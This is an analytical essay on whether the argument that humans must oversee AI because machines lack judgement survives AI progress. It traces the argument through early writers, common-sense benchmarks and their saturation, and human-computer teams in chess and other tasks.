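# Keeping humans in charge because machines lack judgement: what happens to the argument as AI improves

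## The argument that people must decide because machines cannot

Human oversight is any arrangement that gives people the power to check, correct, stop or refuse what an AI system does. A hospital that makes a doctor sign off a computer's reading of a scan practises it, and so does an army that requires an officer's order before a weapon fires. One defence of such arrangements goes back to the early years of electronic computing: the machine lacks something that the decision needs. People have called the missing thing common sense, judgement, intuition, wisdom or a grasp of context. This defence is the capability-ceiling argument, according to which people must stay in charge of a task because it needs a faculty that machines lack, either for now or for ever. In steps, with F standing for the faculty:

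1. The task needs F.
2. Machines lack F.
3. People have F, and will use it in the role that the rule gives them.
4. So people must decide.

Most of the disagreement has been about step 2, because machines keep changing, but step 1 can also fail on its own. Callers once told a telephone operator whom they wanted to reach, so connecting a call required someone who understood speech. Dial exchanges removed that requirement, even though machines still could not understand speech.

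Step 3 makes a separate claim about people. The person must have F, and the role must let them use it, which takes time, information, attention and the power to refuse. A clerk who has to approve a recommendation every few seconds may have excellent judgement but no chance to apply it. Step 2 can then be true (the machine has no judgement), but the conclusion doesn't follow because nobody is exercising judgement. The sensible response may be to redesign the clerk's job or remove the machine.

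The argument also depends on the unstated premise that F matters more than whatever the machine does better. Most tasks require several abilities. A capability gap, meaning a measured difference between human and machine performance, can favour the person on one ability and the machine on another, and a person who understands the context may still make more mistakes overall.

### Some terms

Two human roles come up constantly, and a supermarket attendant can fill both. When a shopper scans a bottle of wine at a self-service till, the till stops until the attendant has checked the shopper's age. Here the attendant is a *human in the loop*, someone who must approve each decision before it takes effect. The attendant also watches a row of tills that run by themselves, and walks over if something looks wrong. In this role the attendant is a *human on the loop*, someone who watches a system act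 by itself and can intervene. For step 3, the person approving decisions must properly examine each case, while the person watching must stay alert over long stretches in which nothing happens.

Testing step 2 requires a way to measure what machines can do. The usual tool is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test items for comparing systems with each other or with people. A teacher who sets the same twenty spelling words every year has a benchmark for pupils. If nearly everyone eventually gets nineteen or twenty right, the teacher can no longer tell a good speller from an excellent one. A benchmark for machines reaches *saturation* in the same way, when the best systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them from each other or from people. Saturation removes one piece of evidence for step 2, but it doesn't show that machines have F. They may do well only on those test items, just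 as the pupils may have learned only those twenty words.

### Air traffic control, 1951

A much-cited early division of labour between people and machines comes from a plan for American air traffic control. Ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University advised the government's Air Navigation Development Board on which jobs to leave to people. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) judged people better than the machines of the day at six things: detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at five: applying force quickly and smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely,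 reasoning deductively (including calculating), and doing many things at once.

The group took judgement to mean a controller's ability to act well in an emergency that is not quite like any earlier one, by drawing on similar cases seen or merely heard about. It attributed this ability largely to selective memory, and concluded that a control system needs people to the extent that its designers fail to reduce the work to preset procedures. The group therefore accepted both steps 1 and 2, but only for the machines of its time. The psychologists warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, and wrote that judgement "has not yet been built into a machine".

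They were much less confident about step 3. In one of the four designs they considered, automatic equipment ran the traffic while a person watched and took over in emergencies, an arrangement now called a human on the loop. They thought this was a bad job to give anyone. People grow bored and inattentive during long spells of inactivity, and sometimes fall asleep. A watcher also can't make a good decision immediately, because that depends on knowing the traffic picture at that moment and for a short time before it. Even the first physical response takes time. In one set of flight experiments they cite, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then let them see their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls. A pilot who relies on the autopilot may also lose the ability to fly by hand. Losing a skill through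 disuse after a machine takes over the task is now called deskilling.

Fitts and colleagues therefore proposed that machines should monitor people, rather than the reverse, for instance by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. But they described some of their answers as little better than informed opinion, and they listed the claim that people are poor monitors as a hypothesis to test. Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, expected readers to dispute it. Still, the elements of the problem were present in 1951. People had judgement that machines lacked, but having them monitor machines, one of the most natural ways of keeping a person in charge, seemed to waste it.

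### "Not yet"

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider drew a similar line between people and computers, and said he expected it to move. His *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. When he tracked his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He also wanted people available to handle very unlikely events, because there are so many kinds that the chance of at least one happening is too high to ignore.

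But Licklider called the partnership "probably not the ultimate paradigm", and was willing to concede that machines alone would do the best thinking in the distant future. A study group looking at Air Force research had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left 5 years to build the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He hedged even on goal-setting, which he said people would do "at least in the early years".

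He also noticed that some systems of his time were meant to be fully automatic but fell short, so their operators mainly did whatever the engineers had failed to automate. That role exists only because of the current limits of engineering. Each technical advance takes away some of the work and may leave the operators with a mix of duties that nobody would have designed on purpose.

### "Never"

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that digital computers could not reproduce a large part of human intelligence. His argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) starts from the fact that these computers apply explicit rules to separate, definite items of data. A remark about a knife means one thing at dinner, another in an operating theatre and a third in a fight, so a program interpreting it needs a rule for recognising the setting. The features that identify the setting are significant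 only within some wider context, which the program must also recognise by rule, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they never start from meaningless data. They are already in a situation that their bodies, needs and purposes have organised for them.

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas. He thought computers were well suited to two of them, rote association and simple formal problems such as noughts and crosses, and partly suited to a third, complex formal problems such as chess and hard theorems. He thought the fourth, everyday activity without fixed rules, such as understanding ordinary language, was beyond them in principle. He therefore concluded, much as Licklider had, that engineers should combine the machine's calculating power with human insight. His example was a theorem-proving program that had solved an open problem in lattice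 theory while a mathematician steered it, adding axioms when it stalled and deleting formulas that led nowhere. Licklider expected such partnerships to be a temporary stage, but Dreyfus thought they were the best that digital computers could offer in activity without fixed rules.

Dreyfus's "never" is narrower than the book's title suggests. He had no objection in principle to an artificial agent with a body, built from components sufficiently like human ones, and in the long run he looked to non-digital machines. He left open whether a computer could start like a child and learn its way to intelligence, though he saw little reason for hope. His empirical case rested on computers' failure to become chess champions, prove interesting theorems or translate languages. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, he granted that these failures do not prove intelligent machines impossible, but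 argued that the optimists still had to show how a program could capture the human context or do without it.

Digital computers have since done all three things. Translation damages Dreyfus's argument most, because he had put it in the fourth area, where his table of suitable programs has the single entry "None". Modern translation systems learned from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote out, so Dreyfus may well have been right about the method he was attacking. But a limit on one method is no longer a reason to keep a human translator in charge once engineers switch to another.

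The claim that machines will never have F requires showing that no machine of the relevant kind could have it, and a single machine that has F refutes the claim. A current measurement is enough to show that machines do not have F yet, but the measurement goes out of date. Legislators or managers create a problem when they base a rule on "not yet" without setting a review date, because the rule then looks as though it were based on "never".

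### "Ought not"

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that people should keep some decisions even if machines could make them. In 1966 he had created ELIZA, an early chatbot, and it worried him that users thought the program was intelligent. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes even get them right, but wrote that "they ought not be given such tasks" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024). Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes him on a system that would interview patients at a psychiatric clinic and write up their profiles. Weizenbaum accepted that engineers could build it, but asked whether it was appropriate to give that work to a machine. He held that however intelligent machines became, there would be "acts of thought that ought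 to be attempted only by humans".

An argument of this kind does not need step 2. If a judge should be human whether or not a computer judges better, then no test result can count against the rule. Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023) reads Weizenbaum this way, as setting limits on what people should ask of computers. But in the passage on judges, Weizenbaum adds that, because nobody yet knows how to build a wise computer, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This is a "not yet" argument with a moral conclusion, and it again depends on a faculty that computers lack. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the book, supports a third reading, in which Weizenbaum holds that computers will *always* lack compassion and wisdom, and that they can decide, which is calculation, but cannot choose, which takes judgement.

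These readings lead to different conclusions if we imagine a computer that is wise by any standard Weizenbaum would have accepted. The argument from "now" would no longer apply, and the argument from "always" would have been mistaken. Only the plain "ought not" would remain, and it needs a reason that doesn't depend on anything the machine lacks. Weizenbaum offered a possible reason, that a computer would reach even its correct decisions on bases no human being should be willing to accept. This objection is about how the computer decides, so better decisions wouldn't answer it. But he would still have to explain what is wrong with those bases, and if his explanation is that they contain no wisdom, he is relying on step 2 again.

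### What happens to the role when the premise fails

A rule that people must decide can outlast the reason for it. If a machine acquires the ability it was supposed to lack, or the task turns out not to need that ability, four things can happen to the human role.

People may simply *drop* it. Passenger lifts used to have attendants, and building owners stopped employing them once automatic controls could do the work.

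They may keep the role and *give it a new reason*, such as that somebody must answer for the decision, or that the person affected never agreed to let a machine make it. This changes the ground of oversight, meaning the reason that justifies giving people authority over a machine's decisions, but leaves the role as it was. That isn't dishonest in itself, since a role can have more than one good reason. But the new reason might not have led anyone to design this particular role. For example, wanting somebody to be answerable does not obviously require a person to approve every case.

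Or people *redefine the missing faculty*. They still say that machines lack understanding, for example, but by understanding they now mean something more than the old test measured. Sometimes this is a correction, because the old test was too easy. To tell a correction from an attempt to save the argument, it helps to ask the person making the change to state in advance what a machine would have to do to count as having the faculty in the new sense.

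Finally, the role may *survive on paper*. A named person still signs or watches, but the decisions are the same as they would be without that person. Fitts and colleagues described a bored monitor who was already close to this in 1951, when the machine had no judgement at all, so step 3 can fail and leave the role empty without any progress in AI. The wording of the rule won't show this, so somebody has to count how often the reviewer changes an outcome and check whether the changes were improvements.

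## Common sense: the tests that were meant to be hard for machines

Common sense is everyday knowledge of how objects and people behave, such as that a full cup spills if you tip it and that people resent insults. Nearly every adult has it, so a rule that keeps people in charge because of their common sense can put almost anyone in charge. Common sense is awkward to test because people rarely state it and don't notice themselves using it.

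### One changed word

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed testing common sense through pronouns. Their first example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", where "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase, although the grammar is the same. A reader gets both right by knowing that an object has to be smaller than the container it goes into. The test is named after Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who published a pair of sentences like this in 1972.

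The test gives a program one sentence from each pair, picked at random. Guessing scores 50 per cent on average. So does any fixed rule, such as always choosing the noun nearest the pronoun, because a rule that works for one sentence in a pair fails for the other.

Levesque and colleagues also tried to close off shortcuts. They ruled out a pair of sentences in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, or carcinogenic, since only women can be pregnant and a program could answer without reading the rest of the sentence. They also wanted sentences to be "Google-proof", meaning that a program couldn't find the answer by counting which words occur together in a large body of text. In a sentence about a racing car overtaking a school bus, they replaced the racing car with a delivery truck, because racing cars and speed often appear together in print. The only explanation that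 made sense to them was that people answer such questions by using what they know about the world.

"The Winograd Schema Challenge" considers claiming that a program that passed its test would almost certainly be thinking in the full human sense, but settles for the weaker claim that it would be doing something we'd call thinking in a person. The paper expects the winner to need knowledge of space, time, emotions and much else, probably written out in a formal language, but is open to a statistical method if that works better.

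### From guessing to 90 per cent

The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place at an AI conference in 2016, with $25,000 for a program that scored at least 90 per cent in each of two rounds. The first round had 60 pronoun problems, most of them from existing books and articles. The second would have used true Winograd schemas, but no program got that far. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that the best of the six systems scored 58 per cent, after a correction for a formatting fault, and the worst 32 per cent. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) describes how the organisers tried a larger pool of problems on 21 people, whose answers matched the intended ones 91 per cent of the time. Anyone arguing in 2016 that machines lacked common sense could cite this gap as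 clear evidence.

The gap closed in little more than three years. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2018 language models, which learn by predicting words in huge quantities of text, still did no better on one version of the test than a program that always gives the most common answer. In May 2019 a model reached 72.5 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1 per cent.

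Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) were suspicious of their own score of 90.1 per cent, and in *WinoGrande* they announced it alongside a replacement test of about 44,000 problems. Paid online workers wrote 77,000 questions, and other workers checked them, leaving 53,000 that were clear and that nobody could answer from the words next to the pronoun alone. A program then filtered out questions with patterns that people miss. It repeatedly trained 64 simple classifiers on numerical summaries of the questions and removed the questions that the classifiers most reliably got right. One discarded pair concerns a monkey who loved playing with balls but ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting (or dull). A program can solve it by matching the pleasant word to the thing the monkey loved, without knowing anything about monkeys or toys.

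About 12,000 questions survived the filter, and most of the rejects went into an extra training set. People scored 94.0 per cent on the new test. The best models scored between 59.4 and 79.1 per cent, depending on how many training questions they were given, so a good part of the gap between people and machines had returned. But *WinoWhat* (2025) reports a score of 87.5 per cent for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

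### What a high score leaves open

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A mathematics exam in French has low construct validity for pupils who read only English, because it mostly measures their French. Saturation is good evidence that machines have the ability only if the test has high construct validity.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, examined how models had achieved their Winograd scores. They took a model trained on WinoGrande that got 89.7 per cent of the original sentences right, and gave it a point only when it got both sentences of a pair right. Its score fell to 79.4 per cent. Some fall was inevitable, since pure guessing drops from 50 to 25 per cent under this rule. But the model failed about a fifth of the pairs and about a tenth of the sentences, which implies that it got one sentence right and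 one wrong in each failed pair. In those pairs it gave the same answer to both sentences, even though the one word that differed between them changed the correct answer.

Next they deleted the two candidate nouns, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Nobody can tell what "it" refers to in these fragments, so a model with no shortcuts should score 50 per cent. The model scored 60.7 per cent on the original set and 53.1 per cent on WinoGrande, which suggests that the filter had removed most of the clues. However, such shortcuts explain only part of the model's success. It still scored 89.5 per cent on the original sentences when those that human checkers had marked as solvable by word association were excluded.

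Some test items had also leaked into training data. Levesque and colleagues had called their sentences Google-proof on the assumption that the answers weren't on the web, but the organisers published the collection online, and Elazar and colleagues note that some of it was in GPT-3's training text. They also tested models that had no practice on Winograd-style questions and found that they did no better than chance under the stricter scoring. They concluded that most of the apparent progress came from practice. That was a fair conclusion about the models of 2021, but as Kocijan and colleagues point out, it doesn't cover later models that succeeded without such practice.

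The average score on even a valid test can hide rare failures. Suppose a system gets one such sentence in a thousand wrong, at random. It has a 76 per cent chance of a perfect score on all 273 sentences (0.999 to the power 273), but it will still make about a thousand mistakes in a million uses. That many misread pronouns would be a nuisance in a translation service, but if the mistakes were misread road scenes, they would be a reason to keep a person at the wheel.

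These weaknesses are common well beyond pronoun tests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) selected 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models from 46,114 papers at leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each benchmark worked. Most of the papers (78.2 per cent) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to, 32.4 per cent compared the results with a human baseline, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing scores. One of their examples is an exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use convenient numbers, so a model's score won't predict how well it handles awkward ones. They also observe that common-sense tests make it hard to separate a model's reasoning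 from what it already knows.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation across 60 text benchmarks. They define a benchmark as saturated when the leading models score too close together to separate and are near the best score so far, with no comparison to human performance. For each benchmark they divided the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error (the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce), and converted the ratio, R, into an index, S = exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1. To stop the largest tests from dominating, they treated a test of *n* items as though it had only √*n*, so a test of 2,500 items counts as 50. If the top model scores 95 per cent on such a test and the fifth scores 93, the standard error is about 4.7 points, R is 0.42 and S is 0.84. If the fifth scores 85, S drops to 0.06.

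By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with S at 0.7 or more. The share was 42.9 per cent among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 per cent among those older than five years, though the age trend by itself was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks did so. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as items are added. The index also rises when five models are equally bad. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat saturation as a sign of mastery only where the benchmark was already valid.

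### The successors

Scores on newer tests have also risen, often faster. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, though it tests academic knowledge more than common sense. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best score was 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent using tools.

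François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests come closer to the original idea of a test that is easy for people and hard for machines. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. At least two members of the public with no special training solved each puzzle in the second version, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The winning entry in the 2025 competition, which limits computing power, scored 24.03 per cent. The 2026 winner scored 91.25 per cent, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Systems built on commercial models had reached that level sooner, and The Decoder already described the first two versions as effectively saturated when the third came out in March 2026.

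The third version consists of small video games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Scoring compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number taken by first-time human players. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score as 0.51 per cent at launch and 7.78 per cent in July. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the same model reached 99.9 per cent with a different test arrangement.

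The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saved, while the other preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories for reuse. OpenAI had complained about the standard approach in July, reporting in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its previous model scored three times as high when its earlier reasoning was kept. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but the point is sound. A person who forgot most of their reasoning between moves would do badly too, and we wouldn't blame their common sense. So a test with poor construct validity can also understate what machines can do.

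SimpleBench is the main test that uses trick questions about everyday situations. It has over 200 multiple-choice questions on space, time, social situations and misleading wording. Nine people averaged 83.7 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 per cent in an early round of testing, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro later scored 76.4 per cent. The site's introduction lists Claude Fable's 81.9 per cent as the top score and is still subtitled "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models". By 8 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 86.6 per cent, above the human average, according to a snapshot of the leaderboard in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026).

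The human figure is uncertain because it rests on 225 answers, 25 from each of nine people. Its standard error is about 2.5 points even if the nine were typical of everyone else, and the model's lead is 2.9 points. The safest conclusion is that the test no longer separates the best models from a handful of ordinary people.

### Moving the goalposts, or replacing a bad ruler

One reading of this history is that critics change the standard once machines meet it. In 2012 the designers of the Winograd test said that passing it would be behaviour we'd call thinking in a person. Ten years later two of the three, Davis and Morgenstern, joined Kocijan in concluding that it had not been an adequate test of common sense. Some of the replacements also depart from the original standard. Levesque and colleagues wanted questions that an untrained relative could answer immediately, whereas SimpleBench sets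 deliberate traps, and its human testers missed about one question in six. Comparisons can also favour people in less obvious ways. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models trail people at understanding simple statements, and argues that the original work overestimated the people and underestimated the models.

The other reading is that each test was a poor measure and deserved replacing. I find this persuasive for the Winograd test, mainly because researchers criticized it before programs did well on it. In February 2011, when programs could do little better than guess, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce ingenious tricks for one narrow kind of sentence and no progress on understanding. Two months later another researcher, Ed Hovy, predicted that a smart graduate student could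 crack it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

An exam designed for people can also mislead when a machine takes it. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that a bar exam works for people because the understanding they need to pass carries over into legal practice, while a language model's pass shows only that it can produce correct-looking answers. That may be right, but a critic who argues this then has to name a test that would show understanding in a machine.

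Kocijan and colleagues suggested testing machines with open questions about a long document, a new task given through spoken or written instructions, or live questioning that probes how deeply they understand. Language models now do the first two routinely, so a critic who adopts these tests must also say how well and how reliably a machine has to perform. The "poor measure" reading also becomes harder to defend each time machines pass a new test. ARC-AGI-3 kept a hidden set of games so that nobody could memorise them, and used first-time human players as the standard, yet within about six months a model came close to a perfect score in one of the two setups.

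Kocijan and colleagues draw another lesson, which bears directly on human oversight. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, a machine would have to use it too. On their account, the task never needed common sense, so step 1 of the capability-ceiling argument failed, as it did with the telephone exchange.

Suppose an insurer's rules require a clerk to approve every payment "because software lacks common sense", but name no test for it. If critics have been raising the standard each time machines meet it, the reason is out of date and the rule needs a different one. If the tests were bad, the high scores don't refute the reason, but the insurer has no good evidence for it either. It also has no evidence that a clerk with a long queue applies common sense to each claim. In either case, the insurer could say which mistakes it fears, such as paying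 for the theft of a car that the owner had already scrapped. It could then plant claims like that among the ordinary ones and count how many the software and the clerks each catch.

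## Chess, and the claim that a person with a machine beats either alone

People long treated chess as a game that needed intuition. Skill at chess is also easier to measure than common sense, because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. In 1985 Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. As world champion he beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996, then lost the rematch in 1997. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that the result dismayed AI researchers, who had hoped for a machine with human creativity and intuition. Deep Blue instead examined 200 million moves a second, and Kasparov compared its intelligence to an alarm clock's. It beat the world champion without intuition, which refuted step 1 of the capability-ceiling argument but not step 2.

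The fallback argument was that if the machine calculates and the person understands, the two together might beat either alone, a condition called complementarity. A person then has a reason to stay involved even when the machine is the stronger player, if the person adds something the machine lacks.

### What the person was supposed to add

Kasparov tried the idea in León in 1998, in a match against Veselin Topalov that he called "advanced chess". Each player had a PC running a chess program, which guarded against tactical blunders. Kasparov wrote that this left the players free to concentrate on "strategic planning". A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers they drew 3–3, and Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match couldn't test whether a person with a machine beats either alone, because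 no computer played by itself.

The missing comparison came in 2005, when the online site Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to people, programs and mixed teams, which players call centaurs. Two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, entered, and both went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Yet Hydra was strong enough to lead Britain's top grandmaster, Michael Adams, 2.5–0.5 halfway through a match later that month (ChessBase, 2005).

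Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the Freestyle Chess Tournament with three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, and reports that the field included grandmasters rated 1,000 points higher. With that gap, the weaker player would normally score less than one point in a hundred games. In the final, Cramton and Stephen beat a grandmaster who had a strong colleague and computers of his own.

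Kasparov credited the mixed teams' early success to human strategic guidance. But the amateurs were much weaker strategists than the grandmasters they beat, so he attributed their win to their skill at "coaching" the computers, and summed it up as "Weak human + machine + better process". The person's supposed contribution thus changed from understanding chess to understanding chess programs.

The winners' account, in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), supports a mixture of the two. They picked a few candidate moves, divided the analysis between them and compared the verdicts of different programs, whose weaknesses they knew well. They also prepared their openings thoroughly. Stephen had tested one opening in hundreds of computer games, and used it to win the third game of the final. Nearly all the programs preferred a pawn move at one point in that game, but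 the winners overruled them and moved their queen to force their opponent's queen onto a worse square.

### When did the advantage disappear?

The evidence is mixed on when engines (chess programs) overtook teams of people and engines, though essays on AI often give the year as 2017. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), for instance, repeats that date from an essay in the medical journal JAMA.

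Even the early advantage depends on how it is measured. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan (2013) compared 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with 849 by engines playing alone in those years, checking the moves against those chosen by a stronger, later engine. Mixed teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the later engine's choices, but their errors were slightly larger on average than those of engines playing alone.

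By 2014 the human-machine teams had only a small lead over engines playing alone. Arno Nickel directed a 30-player tournament that year. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds the teams led the engines 53.5 to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. If the two sides were equally strong, a split at least that uneven in the 37 decisive games would occur by chance about one time in ten. The teams also had the advantage of moving first in 54 of the 96 games. One privately built engine on powerful hardware scored level against them.

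Nickel thought people still helped by choosing between moves that the engines rated equal, and by steering towards positions that a particular engine handled badly. But people also used up time and made mistakes operating the software. In one game, a player missed a winning move because he trusted several engines that scored it as a draw. His opponent had seen the move because a different engine was analysing it.

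The 2017 date seems to come from a tournament called the Ultimate Challenge, in which an engine entry named Zor finished first and the best mixed team third. A participant, Ozymandias, posted unofficial tables during the event in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. After 20 games, Zor had three wins and 17 draws, only one win more than three mixed teams, which each had two wins and 18 draws. Zor had also met two much weaker opponents earlier in the event, and the second repeated the first one's losing opening. The labels were unreliable too, since Ozymandias found eight entries that the official database had wrongly marked as engines or as teams.

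Afterwards, in a discussion titled *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias still thought that a team played better than an engine, but called the difference negligible and said the choice was now about style. Thomas Zipproth, who built an opening book for engines, added that most wins had come from mistakes in such books or from games against a few weak entrants. This supports the claim that people's contribution had become too small to measure by 2017, but it doesn't show that engines were beating good teams.

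The human contribution lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes beating the Russian champion in 2017 with a new twelfth move he had prepared. People and engines had overlooked the move because it appears at first to lose a piece. After engines built on neural networks arrived, Edwards took his world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. The next final, which began in 2022, produced 126 draws and no wins, according to a post in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*.

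A table full of draws is a saturated benchmark. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most of these players believe, the results cannot reveal a better engine or a wiser person. The frequency of draws also explains how an admirer of mixed teams, in ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, could think that even DeepMind's AlphaZero would struggle to win one game against them. The admirer may well be right, but a person who simply plays the engine's moves would be just as hard to beat.

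### What became of the role

In chess games that allow engines, people mostly no longer add anything measurable to the choice of moves. They still choose every move in ordinary tournaments because the rules ban engines during play. According to TechSpot, the engine Stockfish is rated nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player in history. Carlsen still plays because spectators want to see what people can do, and a stronger Stockfish wouldn't change that.

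People also still run the game. They decide what counts as winning, which correspondence players have recently had to reconsider. In November 2025, readers of ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* argued over a scoring system that can split a draw 3–1 in favour of the side with more material. The organisers of the Ultimate Challenge changed their tie-break rule during the event, in a notice explaining why Zor would probably keep its lead. Human arbiters also direct tournaments. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) records a final that lasted nearly four years, in which a second arbiter took over after the first died.

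Software and people both play a part in policing chess. Websites use software to detect players who secretly consult an engine, and Kasparov wondered in 2010 whether the detection programs were any less intelligent than the playing programs. But people decide whether consulting an engine counts as cheating, and the rule varies between tournaments.

None of these jobs depended on playing better than the engine. A modest club player could rule on a grandmaster's illegal move long before computers played well, because the arbiter's authority came from the organisers and from the players' agreement to the rules. So chess doesn't support the idea that people lose every kind of authority over a task once a machine does it better.

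### Does the pattern hold outside chess?

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, Schneier (2025) expects tasks with factual answers to follow the pattern of chess, with the human-machine pair doing best for a period and the machine later doing better alone. The writer Gwern went further in 2018, predicting that no human-machine pairing would stay useful for more than ten years. One reader of *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) objected that chess is a poor guide because its players see everything relevant and choose from a limited set of moves.

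Experiments on other tasks give better evidence. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. They used Hedges' g to put different tasks on one scale. It is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations of individual scores.

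The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A study that compares only assisted with unassisted people will therefore report a benefit even where the AI alone would have done better.

The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The type of task also mattered. There were losses when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and a gain when they created something such as text or images (g = 0.19), though that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

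One set of experiments in the review changed the task but kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy of 73 per cent the same. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

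Chess simulations suggest that choosing well between two players' moves takes more than skill at chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong human amateur, with Leela, which learned entirely by playing itself. When the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. Against one opponent, Maia scored 40 per cent alone and Leela 35. With a very strong engine as manager, the pair scored 50 per cent, although that engine would have scored 94 by playing its own moves. It evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, and so failed to anticipate what the weaker players would do next. A manager trained only to recognise which player did better in which positions reached 54 per cent.

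Shoresh and Loewenstein also estimated what a team could achieve with an "oracle" that could simulate how each choice would turn out. The oracle reached 80 per cent, and it still found useful moves from Maia when Leela was far stronger. But in those very unequal teams, neither of the realistic managers could identify such moves well enough to beat Leela alone.

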